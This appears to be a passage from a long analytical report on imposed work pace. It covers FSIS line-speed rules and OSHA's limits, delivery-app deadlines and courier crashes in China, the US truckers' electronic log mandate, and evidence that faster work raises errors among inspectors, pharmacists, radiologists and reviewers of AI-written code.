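FSIS says the law does not allow it to regulate worker safety. The meat inspection law directs it to protect consumers and make sure slaughter is humane, and its power over working conditions covers only its own inspectors. The agency now says that if it ever regulated the safety of plant employees, it exceeded its authority.

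FSIS also claims that it has no duty even to analyse the effect on workers. It relies on *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision about a planned railway that would have carried oil in Utah. Opponents wanted the federal agency that approved the railway to study the environmental effects of the extra drilling and refining. The court held that the agency did not have to, because it had no authority over the drilling or refining. FSIS concludes that this decision overrules the 2021 judgment against it.

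That conclusion is open to challenge. The railway case concerned a law on environmental reviews, while the Minnesota court applied the general requirement that agencies consider important comments and explain their decisions. The oil wells in the railway case were also separate projects controlled by others, whereas FSIS would itself be permitting faster slaughter lines and could prevent any resulting harm by keeping the cap.

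FSIS could reply that it may keep a speed cap only for a reason Congress has given it. On this view, if inspectors no longer need the cap, FSIS must remove it, regardless of the effect on workers. The legal question is whether an agency that may not make rules to protect workers may still consider their safety when it relaxes a rule made for another purpose. FSIS used to think it could. A court would not have to accept either the agency's old view or its new one, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

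FSIS has a better chance in court than it had in 2021, even if its reading of the railway case is wrong. This time it explains why it changed its position, and it would remove the yearly statements that the court found inconsistent with that position. It can also fall back on the pig study, which found no increase in risk at five of the six plants, although four of those five results were inconclusive. But FSIS accepts that plants can hold the risk down through staffing, so the study is a poor basis for its claim that line speeds "do not meaningfully impact worker safety" in plants that are free to speed up without adding workers.

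### What OSHA can do

OSHA has the authority that FSIS says it lacks, but it has no rule on the pace of work or on repetitive strain. It briefly had one. In November 2000, after a decade of work, OSHA issued an ergonomics standard that covered most industries. If a worker reported a musculoskeletal disorder, the employer had to check whether the job involved certain risks, such as repeating the same motion every few seconds for more than two hours at a stretch. If so, the employer might have to analyse the job and reduce the hazard. Many jobs on a slaughter line would have met that description.

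OSHA estimated that each year the standard would cost employers $4.5 billion and bring benefits of $9.1 billion. Business groups expected much higher costs. In March 2001 Congress repealed the standard under the Congressional Review Act, a law that lets it cancel recent regulations by a simple majority, and President George W. Bush signed the repeal. The act also forbids an agency to reissue a cancelled rule in substantially the same form unless a new law allows it. OSHA could still write a different ergonomics rule, but nobody knows how different it would have to be.

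Without a standard, OSHA relies on the general duty clause of the 1970 law that created it. The clause requires every employer to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. FSIS cites the clause as a reason workers would still have protection without a line-speed cap, and notes that it covers ergonomic hazards.

The general duty clause is hard to use against a fast line. To enforce a numerical limit, an inspector needs only to show that the plant exceeded it, but under the clause OSHA has to prove that the particular job is hazardous, that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard, that serious harm was likely and that a feasible change would have reduced the hazard. In a 1997 case against the bakery company Pepperidge Farm, the commission that hears appeals against OSHA citations agreed that the clause can apply to ergonomic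 hazards. It upheld citations for heavy lifting, but rejected those for repetitive work because OSHA had not proved that further improvements were feasible.

OSHA's penalties are also modest. In 2025 its maximum fine for one serious violation that was neither wilful nor repeated was $16,550, while FSIS's midpoint estimate implies savings of more than $12 million a year for each of the 21 plants. An order to fix the hazard could cost a plant much more than the fine, but OSHA has to win the case first. OSHA inspectors also visit only occasionally, whereas FSIS has staff on the line during every shift.

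The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, petitioned OSHA in 2013 for a mandatory standard on the speed of work in meat and poultry plants. OSHA refused in 2015, saying it lacked the resources to write one. According to FSIS, OSHA also said that force, posture, cold and repetition all contribute to injuries, so a rule would have to address more than line speed. That is a good argument against relying on line speed alone, but not against having a rule. Some states have gone further than OSHA. For example, Minnesota has required larger meatpacking plants to have an ergonomics programme since 2024.

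### Support, opposition and the rules in December 2026

Meat companies support both proposals. The Meat Institute, a trade association, says in *USDA FSIS Line Speed Rules will Improve Affordability of Pork and Poultry* that permanent rules would give its members the certainty they need to invest. Waivers can expire or be challenged in court, and a company may hesitate to build a faster line if it might later have to slow it down.

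The government's main argument for the proposals is that they would lower food costs for American families (USDA, 2026). In FSIS's model, pork would be about 3%, or 14 cents a pound, cheaper after ten years. The agency concedes that companies might keep some or all of the savings as profit.

The National Chicken Council's *NCC Submits Comments Supporting USDA Proposal to Increase Chicken Line Speeds* (2026) puts the industry's injury rate at 2.4 per 100 full-time workers in 2024, compared with 3.3 in all food manufacturing. Both rates are averages for whole workforces. The council also reports that Salmonella illnesses per million pounds of chicken have fallen by 9.2% since the waivers began. That figure covers all the chicken people ate, including chicken from plants without waivers, so it is weak evidence about the effects of faster lines.

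Unions and the consumer groups in the Safe Food Coalition object to the lack of protection for workers. Opponents in Congress have tried to restrict faster lines by statute. In 2020 Senator Cory Booker introduced a bill to suspend line-speed waivers during the pandemic, when workers stood close together and fell ill in large numbers. The bill did not pass. Congress could settle the argument over authority by passing a law that requires FSIS to consider workers or OSHA to limit the pace of work.

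The comment period closed on 20 April 2026. In July, the National Chicken Council's *OIRA Releases 2026 Regulatory Plan and Unified Agenda* (2026) reported that FSIS was working towards a final rule on poultry. FSIS appears not to have issued a final rule for poultry or pork by early December 2026. The limits therefore remain 140 chickens a minute, 55 turkeys a minute and 1,106 pigs an hour, except at plants with waivers.

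The six pork plants may keep running at their trial speeds while the rulemaking lasts. If FSIS abandons the proposal, their waivers end and they must slow down, which the agency estimates would cost the industry about $105 million a year in lost savings. If FSIS adopts it, the plants will no longer need waivers, and the United Food and Commercial Workers would have to persuade a court again.

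## Do app-set delivery and driving times cause crashes?

Delivery apps set a courier's pace by giving each order a deadline, and the main risk of hurrying is a crash rather than an overuse injury. Tight deadlines probably cause some crashes. Many riders say they run red lights to save time, and police in two Chinese cities recorded fewer rider crashes or traffic incidents after platforms began extending deadlines to cover time spent waiting at lights. But most studies of couriers rely on self-reports, and the Chinese police figures have no comparison group. The strongest study of hurrying on the road is about American truckers, and it tested a limit on hours rather than a deadline.

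### From a predicted trip to a deadline

Meituan, a large Chinese delivery platform, sets the deadline for a meal by making four estimates of the delivery time and using the longest, according to Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021). A machine-learning model produces one estimate from the order's details and local supply and demand. The other three are based on the city's roads and traffic, the time each step usually takes, and the distance.

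Food delivery riders in China usually have 30 to 60 minutes to deliver an order, according to Chen et al. (2022) in *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers*. One of the 15 riders they interviewed received eight or nine orders at once in peak hours, and occasionally 12. Each order has its own deadline, so a delay at the first address leaves less time for all the others.

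When a platform bases deadlines on past trip times, riders who run red lights can shorten later deadlines for everyone. Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes for a rider who stops at every red light and 27 for one who doesn't, and the deadline is the average of recent trips. If half the riders run the lights, the deadline is 28.5 minutes and the careful riders arrive 1.5 minutes late. If half of the careful riders then start running lights too, the deadline falls to 27.75 minutes, and those who still stop are 2.25 minutes late. As with rank-based targets in warehouses, the deadline gets shorter without anyone deciding to demand faster work. A platform can prevent this by adding a generous margin or leaving illegal riding out of its data. Using the longest of four estimates helps only if at least one of them doesn't depend on how fast people have ridden.

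The average delivery across the Chinese industry took 10 minutes less in 2019 than in 2016, according to Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020). Either such a loop or better routing could explain the drop.

A rider who delivers late can be fined, lose a bonus or lose a good rating. Being paid per delivery adds pressure even without penalties, because a rider who finishes sooner can take another order. In 紫牛新闻's *美团骑手恳谈会在苏州举办， “红灯停表”上线20天，闯红灯率显著下降* (2026), a rider with ten years' experience in Suzhou gives both reasons for running red lights: a delay of a minute or two could make him late, and saving time let him earn more.

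### How often couriers crash

Surveys find that crashes are common, but their results vary widely. *Work-related musculoskeletal disorders among gig-based food delivery workers*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, found that 25% of couriers had been in a road crash. More than 95% of the variation between the studies it pooled reflected something other than chance, so the average is a poor estimate for any one country. *A decision tree model for traffic accident prediction among food delivery riders* found that 45.1% of its riders in Thailand had been in a crash, compared with 38% in an Italian study and 54% in a Vietnamese one. Job stress, fatigue, poor sleep, rain and modified motorcycles helped predict which of the Thai riders had crashed. But a rider who has crashed may remember the job as more stressful, and a survey of working couriers misses those whose injuries made them quit.

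Delivery riders may break traffic rules because they are short of time, rather than because the work attracts reckless people. *Delivery workers' subordinate work in delivery platform companies and street accidents* offers some evidence against recklessness as the explanation. Running red lights was a familiar problem among the workers in that study, yet 88% of them wore helmets, which don't slow a rider down as stopping at a light does. In *From algorithmic efficiency to cascading health burdens*, which analysed what Chinese riders write, many say they would stop breaking traffic rules if they had enough time. This may be an excuse, but it fits the pattern of which precautions couriers take.

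Police records don't rely on memory, but they depend on which crashes the police count. Suzhou, which has 65,000 to 70,000 riders, recorded over 6,800 rider crashes in the first half of 2026, or about ten for every 100 riders. Shanghai, a bigger city, counted only 117 crashes involving parcel and food couriers in 2017, according to Sina Online. Those crashes killed nine people and injured 134, so Shanghai's figure probably left out most minor collisions.

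These figures show that couriers crash often, but not how many crashes a longer deadline would prevent. Platforms know the deadline and route of every order, so they could measure this by giving randomly chosen orders an extra five minutes and comparing their crashes per million orders with the rest. Chen et al. analysed workloads and punctuality in platform records on 100,000 Beijing riders, but did not analyse crashes.

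### China's dispute over delivery times

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Workers Trapped in the System", based on dozens of interviews. It reported that unrealistic time limits at the delivery platforms Meituan and Ele.me pushed riders to speed and run red lights to avoid heavy fines (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). The article caused a public outcry. In July 2021 seven government agencies issued guidelines calling for more relaxed deadlines. According to Mo (2021) in *Policy Digest*, the guidelines also barred platforms from using the strictest algorithm as their standard.

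Fines for late deliveries lasted much longer. Meituan began replacing them in 2022 for riders who work fixed areas and hours. In December 2024 it started testing the change in the city of Quanzhou for riders who choose their own orders, and pledged to end the fines by the end of 2025 (TechNode, *Meituan addresses rider conditions with pledge to end delivery time penalties*, 2024). *Delivery platform reforms prioritize riders' safety over speed* (Ji, 2026) dates their removal to early 2026.

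By November 2026, Meituan and Taobao Flash, the successor to Ele.me, had ended late fines for all riders. They were among 18 platforms that signed agreements on algorithms and work rules after negotiations led by China's official trade union federation, according to *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商，覆盖2500万人* (赵, 2026). The agreements cover more than 25 million of the 84 million people in China's new forms of employment.

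Meituan replaced the fines with points, which riders lose for lateness and gain for punctuality. Riders with too few points must take training or stop accepting orders for a while. The penalty for one late order is now smaller, but a rider who is often late can still lose income, so the deadline still works as a quota.

No Chinese law fixes a minimum delivery time. Shanghai's market regulator (上海市市场监督管理局) explains the current rules in *对市十六届人大四次会议第0958号代表建议的答复* (2026), a reply to a local legislator. Under a voluntary national standard from December 2025, platforms should assume that electric bicycles average no more than 15 km/h. This can end the feedback loop in the earlier example, because past speeding no longer lowers the predicted riding time. Shanghai's industry rules also allow at least 30 minutes for trips of up to 3 km. Riding 3 km at 15 km/h takes 12 minutes, which leaves at least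 18 minutes for waiting at the restaurant, climbing stairs and delivering any other orders.

### Stopping the clock at red lights

On 31 July 2026 Meituan began a trial at 1,100 junctions in Suzhou that extends riders' deadlines by the time they spend waiting at red lights. The traffic police supply live signal data, the app detects when a rider is waiting, and the system adds the time afterwards. Platforms have since expanded the scheme to other cities, including Beijing, Wuxi and Hangzhou.

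Meituan told Sixth Tone, for *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026), that its deadlines used to include an estimated wait at red lights, although some coverage suggests they ignored red lights. How much time riders gain from the pauses therefore depends on whether the platform keeps that estimate in the deadline. Suppose the average wait is two minutes. If the platform keeps the estimate and also adds the actual wait, riders gain two minutes on average. If it removes the estimate, they gain nothing on average, but a rider who waits four minutes at red lights no longer loses two.

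The published results look encouraging:

| Place and change | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|
| Suzhou, from 2021: monitoring and safety training | Crashes per million orders fell 41% in just over a year |
| Suzhou, August 2026: clock stops at red lights | Red-light violations by riders fell 27.5%, rider crashes 12.4% |
| Hangzhou, from September 2026: clock stops at red lights | Traffic incidents involving riders fell 21.5% |
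| Some trial cities: no late fines | Late deliveries rose about 0.8%, complaints fell 12% |

The Suzhou crash figure comes from the traffic police, as reported by China's state broadcaster, 央视新闻, in *缓解骑手“时间焦虑” 外卖“红灯停表”试点满月成效显著* (2026). It compares nearly a month of the trial with an equally long period before it. Based on the crash rate in the first half of the year, a 12.4% fall across Suzhou would mean about 140 fewer crashes a month, more than chance alone would usually produce. But a typhoon hit the city in early August, and platforms suspended deliveries in some areas, according to Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026). The police did not adjust for the number of orders, and fewer deliveries would mean fewer crashes even if everyone rode as before.

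The size of the fall in crashes is also a little surprising. If crashes fell only because riders ran fewer red lights, running red lights must have caused about 45% of crashes before (12.4 ÷ 27.5), which seems high for crashes of every kind. Riders may also have ridden more calmly on the rest of the route, or something else may have reduced crashes.

Hangzhou's figure has a different weakness. 盛 and 李 (2026), in *涉外卖警情下降21.5%，试点两个多月，杭州“红灯停表”实现扩面升级*, report a citywide fall of 21.5% in police incidents involving food delivery, but the trial covered only two districts. Unless most of the incidents happened in those districts, much of the fall probably had other causes.

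Late deliveries rose only slightly after platforms stopped fining riders for lateness, according to 甬派's *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026). That is reassuring for customers but less clearly good news for safety. The results don't measure crashes directly, and if riders had slowed down a great deal, lateness should have risen more, unless the platforms also lengthened the deadlines.

### The platforms' defence

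Platforms point out that they have lengthened deadlines, that their apps warn riders about danger, and that many riders may refuse orders.

Meituan's system can add time automatically in more than 30 situations, such as a slow restaurant or a customer who doesn't answer, according to 中国宁波网's *商家出餐晚了 配送超时由谁担责？* (2026). One rider told Xinhua that orders normally due in 30 minutes got about 50 in heavy rain. But another rider, who is usually punctual, told 甬派 that he would still like five to ten more minutes. In Hangzhou, the trials that stop the clock at red lights add only one or two minutes per order, and riders lose much of their time away from junctions. In a 2024 survey cited in 工人日报's *配送遇红灯计时即暂停，骑手“超时焦虑”迎来新解* (2026), the main reasons riders ran red lights were inexperience, taking on too many orders and waiting for slow restaurants.

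Suzhou's earlier programme, in which police and Meituan shared data on riders' violations and trained offenders, gives some support for warnings and monitoring. Crashes fell by 41% after accounting for the number of orders, a larger fall than in the later trial, but there was no comparison city. On-screen alerts are less convincing. 北京日报's *红灯停表”让守规矩的骑手不再“吃亏* (2026) reports that the red-light message in Beijing often appeared in small text, only four or five seconds before the rider reached the stop line. The message also required the app's navigation to be on, and many experienced riders don't use navigation. Meituan planned to add voice alerts, which should distract riders less than text.

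In Chen et al.'s data from late 2021, riders who could refuse orders made up 62.9% of the workforce but delivered only 40.5% of the orders, so the freedom to refuse protects fewer deliveries than the share of riders who have it suggests. The other riders could not refuse, though they could offer a few orders a day to colleagues. Even riders who can refuse an order have to meet its deadline once they accept it. The median rider who could refuse was on time for 50–60% of orders, compared with 90–100% for the others. Riders with more freedom may hurry less, but they also worked far fewer hours and may have known the streets less well.

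Platforms also limit hours. Meituan logs riders out after 12 hours of deliveries in a day. *防疲劳”机制实行一年，安全与增收如何兼顾？* (姜 and 甘, 2026) describes a rider who was logged out more than 200 times in just over a year and says he is now less tired. The cap could plausibly reduce fatigue, but a rider paid per order can respond to it by trying to fit more orders into each hour. American truckers faced a similar incentive when the government began to strictly enforce limits on their hours.

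### Truckers and the electronic log

US truck drivers may drive at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window. Many used to record their hours on paper, which made it easy to hide extra driving. Since 18 December 2017, federal law has required most of them to use an electronic logging device, which records driving time automatically. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue.

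Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested this prediction by combining data from about four million roadside inspections with all federally recordable truck crashes from January 2017 to September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. Many large companies already used the devices, so the rule changed little for them. This let the researchers compare them with small companies and drivers who own a single truck, for whom the rule changed a lot.

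MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports that the worst violations of the rules on drivers' hours fell by roughly 36% soon after electronic logging devices became mandatory, and by more than 50% once strict enforcement began. But crashes did not fall, and among single-truck owners they rose 11.6%, and among companies with two to 20 trucks 9%, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Citations for unsafe driving, including speeding, rose at companies of every size, but most at the smaller ones that had not used the devices before.

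Drivers might speed up because of how they are paid. FreightWaves reports that nearly all US truckers earn money only for the miles they drive. Suppose a driver used to cover 660 miles in 12 hours at 55 miles an hour but recorded only 11 hours. An electronic log would limit the driver to 11 hours, or 605 miles at the same speed. At $2.34 a mile, the average rate FreightWaves gives, the truck would earn $129 less that day. Averaging 60 miles an hour would make up the difference. Warehouse delays add to the pressure because the 14-hour window keeps running while the driver waits to load. If loading and other stops take four hours, only ten are left for driving.

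This study is much better evidence than the courier surveys because it uses official records and a comparison group. But it covers only the first nine months of the mandate, and drivers and their customers may have adapted since. The American freight market was also unusually busy in 2018, and the comparison with large companies removes the effect of that boom only if it raised traffic equally for companies of every size. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the mandate did not reduce crashes at first than that it caused the whole rise.

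An analyst quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* disputes the finding on speeding. He accepts the crash results but says speeding violations fell, and he credits systems that show managers each truck's speed, which companies often install with the logs. Both accounts could be right about different drivers. An employee whose manager can see the truck's speed has a reason to slow down, but someone who owns a single truck often has no manager watching and keeps the extra money from driving faster.

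## Does an imposed pace cause more mistakes?

Once people have no spare capacity, working faster makes them less accurate. Laboratory experiments show this reliably, but it is harder to show in real workplaces. An employer usually learns of a mistake only if somebody notices and reports it, and busy people may do less of both. AI creates a similar problem for the people who check its output, because it can produce work faster than they can read it.

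### The speed-accuracy trade-off

In 1911 the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer, sorted their answers by how long each had taken, and found that accuracy varied systematically with time. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews a century of later experiments and reports the same relation in monkeys, bumblebees and ants choosing a nest. Heitz and Engle instead imposed the pace, giving people between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds to name the middle letter of a string such as HHSHH. The fastest answers were little better than guesses. With more time, accuracy rose steeply and then levelled off.

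According to the leading explanation, people gather evidence bit by bit and answer once enough of it favours one side. Each bit is unreliable, but the errors average out as more comes in. Someone in a hurry answers on less evidence, so a few misleading bits are more likely to decide the answer. The first bits turn a guess into a fairly confident judgement, and later ones add less and less. Speeding up therefore causes many more mistakes when people are near their limit, but few more when the pace is easy.

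Searching for a flaw produces a similar curve. The eye takes in detail during pauses of about a third of a second, so an inspector with nine seconds gets about 27 glances. If each glance has a 10% chance of landing on the flaw, the inspector will find 94% of flaws. That falls to 85% with six seconds and 61% with three, so the second three-second cut lowers detection by 24 percentage points, compared with 9 for the first.

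*The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973) describes seven studies of factory inspection in which inspectors made more errors at a faster pace, whatever the product. But a faster pace does not always cause more errors. In *The effects of pacing on complex decision-making inspection performance*, 12 people sorted a simulated product into four quality grades and were equally accurate under six kinds of pacing. Perhaps even the fastest pace left them enough time.

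### What an output quota rewards

Suppose an inspector who spends t seconds on each item has this accuracy:

accuracy = 99% − 49% × e^(−(t − 1) ÷ 2)

At one second per item, the inspector is guessing, and accuracy never rises above 99%, however much time is allowed. The last two columns of the table show the number of items checked minus a penalty for mistakes, assuming that each mistake cancels out the value of 5 items in one column and 20 in the other.

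| Seconds per item | Items an hour | Share wrong | Mistakes an hour | Net output, mistake costs 5 items | Net output, mistake costs 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 300 | 1.2% | 4 | 282 | 228 |
| 10 | 360 | 1.5% | 6 | 332 | 249 |
| 8 | 450 | 2.5% | 11 | 394 | 227 |
| 6 | 600 | 5.0% | 30 | 449 | −3 |
| 4 | 900 | 11.9% | 107 | 363 | −1,248 |

Of the paces in the table, 900 items an hour is best if only output counts, 600 is best if each mistake counts as a loss of 5 items, and 360 is best if it counts as a loss of 20. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* calculates this kind of optimum because it is hard to set an inspection speed with ordinary work measurement. An analyst can time how long it takes to pick up a part, but looking at it has no natural end point.

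Rewards and penalties affect how fast and how accurately people work. Heitz describes an experiment by Fitts in which people earned a point for an answer that was both right and fast. In one condition they lost 0.5 points for a right answer that came too late but only 0.1 for a quick wrong one, and another condition reversed these penalties. Changing the points was enough to change both speed and accuracy. A quota based on the number of scans, regardless of mistakes, resembles the condition that favoured speed. Amazon's "stow machine gun" indicator in France instead discouraged workers from scanning too quickly.

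### Pharmacists

*Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services* (Shao, Chan and colleagues, 2020) examines two kinds of pharmacist error at two large Taiwanese hospitals from 2012 to 2018: handing over the wrong medicine and failing to notice that a doctor has prescribed something unsafe. The average pharmacist handled 52 prescriptions per working day. With each extra daily prescription, the rate at which pharmacists suggested corrections to doctors fell by about 2%. It fell even for problems the software had already flagged, such as drug interactions. Over the whole period, the daily workload dropped from 53 prescriptions to 47 and the suggestion rate rose 12%, close to the 14% this estimate implies, though the software also improved in those years.

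Each extra prescription was associated with about 3% fewer recorded dispensing errors from 2012 to 2015, but 0.9% more from 2016 to 2018. Overwork is unlikely to have made pharmacists more careful in the earlier years. They reported the errors themselves, and someone with a long queue may not fill in the form. One hospital recorded 13 errors per 10,000 prescriptions and the other only one, although both used the same reporting system. Such a wide gap is probably due more to differences in reporting habits than in care.

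American evidence points towards more errors but has similar weaknesses. Gorbach (2013), in *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*, found 92 voluntarily reported errors among almost 1.9 million orders that 50 pharmacists verified in a year. Pharmacy Times' *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely* gives the rates by workload: 2.58 errors per 100 shifts at 100 to 200 orders, 8.44 at 201 to 400, and 11.11 above 400. Some increase is expected because more orders give more chances to make a mistake. But errors more than triple between the lowest band and the middle one while orders roughly double, which suggests that the risk per order rose too. There is no sign of a further rise per order above 400 orders. Both results are uncertain because they rest on only 92 errors.

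Malone, Abarca and colleagues (2007), in *Pharmacist workload and pharmacy characteristics*, used payment claims from 672 US pharmacies instead of self-reports. Pharmacies where pharmacists had a higher workload were more likely to dispense drugs that can interact dangerously (odds ratio 1.03). This could be because busy pharmacies serve people who take more medicines. Still, hurrying is likely to cause missed interactions, since a pharmacist can skip a check without customers noticing. Concern about such errors is one reason California bans quotas in chain pharmacies.

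### Radiologists

Hospitals increasingly judge radiology departments by how quickly they deliver reports, often without considering the reports' quality, according to *Radiology reporting*. In an experiment published in 2015, five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 of similar complexity twice as fast. They had 6 major misses in 60 scans at normal speed and 16 in 60 at the faster speed, and four of the five did worse when reading faster.

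The number of major misses in a department would rise by more than the miss rate, because radiologists would also read more scans. At those rates, radiologists working twice as fast would read 120 scans in the time it normally takes to read 60, and would have 32 major misses instead of 6. If no scan has more than one major miss, the number of scans read without one would also rise, from 54 to 88. A department that counted only reports would see its output double without noticing the fivefold rise in major misses.

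Five radiologists are too few to show precisely how large the effect is, and few employers would suddenly double a target. Other experiments are less alarming. *An investigation to ascertain whether or not time pressure influences the accuracy*, by Whitaker and Cox, describes a study by Edwards and colleagues in which 14 radiologists raised fewer false alarms under time pressure. Nearly all of them coped with half their usual time, but they said they could not keep it up. In Whitaker and Cox's own pilot, 21 student radiographers looked for fractures and dislocations. Accuracy was 83% with 15 seconds per image, 78% with 30 seconds and 75% with no limit, differences that could easily be due to chance. The group with 15 seconds raised about half as many false alarms as the others, so extra time may lead people, or at least students, to convince themselves they see injuries that aren't there.

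In ordinary practice, radiologists who read scans more slowly seem to gain little accuracy. *Computed tomographic colonography* examined 4,862 scans of the bowel and found that radiologists who took 16% longer over normal scans detected only about 1% more polyps. They spent an average of half an hour on a normal scan, so most were probably already reading slowly enough that extra time made little difference. These radiologists also chose their own pace, and the quicker ones may have been more skilled. Making a slow reader keep up with a quick one could have quite a different effect.

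Studies of errors in everyday work have two further problems. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* reports that 27 CT scans with discrepancies had taken 25.8 minutes to read on average, against 25.0 for comparison scans. But difficult scans take longer and are easier to misread, which would hide any harm from rushing. The other problem can exaggerate harm, because a shift with more exams has more chances for an error. AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports that shifts with an error averaged 46.6 exams and shifts without one 34.1. If half of all shifts had 20 exams and half had 60, with the same risk per exam, the busy shifts would produce three quarters of the errors. The average error would then occur on a shift of 50 exams, although the average shift would have 40.

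Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* describes a review by Muroff and Berlin, who criticize many papers on the subject for relying on small numbers of radiologists and scans. The criticism is fair, and it applies equally to the reassuring and the worrying studies.

### Slaughter lines

A faster line could make meat less safe because workers might cut into the gut more often and spread its contents, and inspectors might miss more of the contamination. The Safe Food Coalition makes both arguments and cites a 2012 document in which FSIS predicted that faster poultry lines would increase Salmonella unless plants compensated. It also quotes a government inspector who said in 2018 that lines were often "running so fast it is impossible to see anything on the carcass". The coalition includes the union that sued over line speeds, and one inspector's complaint does not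 establish how often defects get through.

Line speeds in poultry plants give some reason for concern. At either 140 or 175 birds a minute, each chicken passes in less than half a second, which gives the inspector time for roughly one glance. Someone with ten seconds per bird could lose a fifth of that time and miss little, but the same proportional cut would make an inspector with only one glance miss much more. However, plant employees have already removed many of the defects, and one glance may be enough to spot a large one.

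FSIS concludes from its own data that faster pork lines are safe for consumers. From 2022 to 2025, inspectors found breaches of the general sanitation rule in 0.73% of checks at the six trial plants and 5.86% at large traditional plants. But the gap was similar in 2020 and 2021 (0.31% against 5.94%), and the trial plants could run fast in both periods, so the gap reflects differences between the plants more than the effect of speed. In the later period, the trial plants did slightly worse than traditional ones on two rules about monitoring and record-keeping.

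The trial plants' Salmonella rate of 1.63% is also less reassuring than it looks, because the earlier national survey had a confidence interval of 0.82% to 2.51%. The plants' rate could have been anywhere from about two-thirds of the national rate to almost twice it. The chicken study that found no significant increase at faster plants is better evidence, because it compared plants in the same years.

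None of these figures measures how accurately inspectors work. Inspectors can't see Salmonella, and a plant that washes and chills its carcasses well can have little of it even if they miss visible defects. Breaches are recorded only when an inspector notices them. A direct test would be to have a second inspector, with plenty of time, recheck random samples of carcasses passed at the normal speed and at the faster one, and count the defects the first inspector missed.

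### Checking what AI produces

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

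The writers' target also set the pace for the people who review their changes, although the reviewers had no quota of their own. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median length of a change rose from 35 lines to 61.

Reviewers mostly reviewed a smaller share of the changes rather than reading twice as fast. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. Because the total number of changes had tripled, this implies about nine times as many changes that no human had reviewed. Reviews with comments rose only about 10% per reviewer, and most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comments. Software took over much of the checking, and the share of changes it reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

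The share of changes that undid earlier ones, known as reverts, stayed flat or fell slightly. In the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes was merged, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. These results are evidence against a collapse in quality, and the automated reviewers may be part of the reason.

A revert, however, happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is easier than repairing it. The revert rate is a good measure of changes that break something immediately, but it can miss a security hole that nobody has exploited yet, code that works but that no one on the team understands, and any fault that a developer patches instead. AI makes patching easier, so fewer faults may end in a revert. Faults that emerge slowly also had little time to appear, because the share of AI-written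 changes rose most steeply after November 2025 and the data end in April 2026.

Less reassuringly, He and colleagues estimate that at the usage levels of April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. Developers may have been clearing old bugs or repairing new ones that AI had introduced, but the researchers had no records to distinguish the two. To investigate, a company could ask experienced engineers to examine a random sample of merged changes in depth, both with and without earlier human review, and count the serious faults.

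The time AI saves doctors varies a great deal. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review from 2025, found that few studies recorded reading time. In one, AI cut it from 170 seconds to 66. In another it made almost no difference, and in a third it increased reading time from 4.03 minutes to 4.66. A hospital that based its reading-time target on the first study would put heavy pressure on radiologists who, like those in the third, saved no time with AI.

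### When faster work stays accurate

A tool can speed up work without causing more mistakes if it removes a step that did nothing for accuracy, such as walking to a shelf or retyping an address. *The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry* (1994) similarly distinguishes hurrying at the same task, which leads to more errors, from changing the whole system of work, which can improve both quality and output. The gain lasts only if the worker keeps some of the time saved. If the employer raises the target enough to use up all of that time, the worker has no more time for judgement than before, and may have less.

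Design can also stop a mistake from doing harm. A barcode check that will not release the wrong medicine works just as well at the end of a hectic shift. A warning is weaker because somebody still has to read it and act. The Taiwanese pharmacists acted on fewer warnings when they were busy. Malone and colleagues found that dangerous drug combinations were more common at pharmacies with certain kinds of automation, including systems that take orders by telephone or internet. Such systems can bring prescriptions in faster without speeding up the checking.

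Finally, people may have had time to spare. An employer can test this by raising the pace in small steps and having someone independent recheck a random sample of the finished work. If 1% of items are wrong at the old pace, the checker would need to recheck about 2,300 items at each pace to have a good chance of noticing that the error rate has doubled. One warehouse picker working at 350 items an hour handles that many in less than a day.

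## What happens to workers' control over their work, and to their stress?

Software that sets the pace of work takes away workers' control over their speed, and often over the order of their tasks and the timing of their breaks. People in jobs with little control are more likely to develop depression, though it is unclear how much of the added risk the jobs cause. The link between low control and heart disease is weaker. Electronic monitoring raises stress slightly on average and doesn't appear to improve performance. But these averages cover very different systems. Office workers whose software monitors and scores them report fairly ordinary levels of stress and control, while the few workers under every kind of monitoring and direction fare worse.

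### What the software decides

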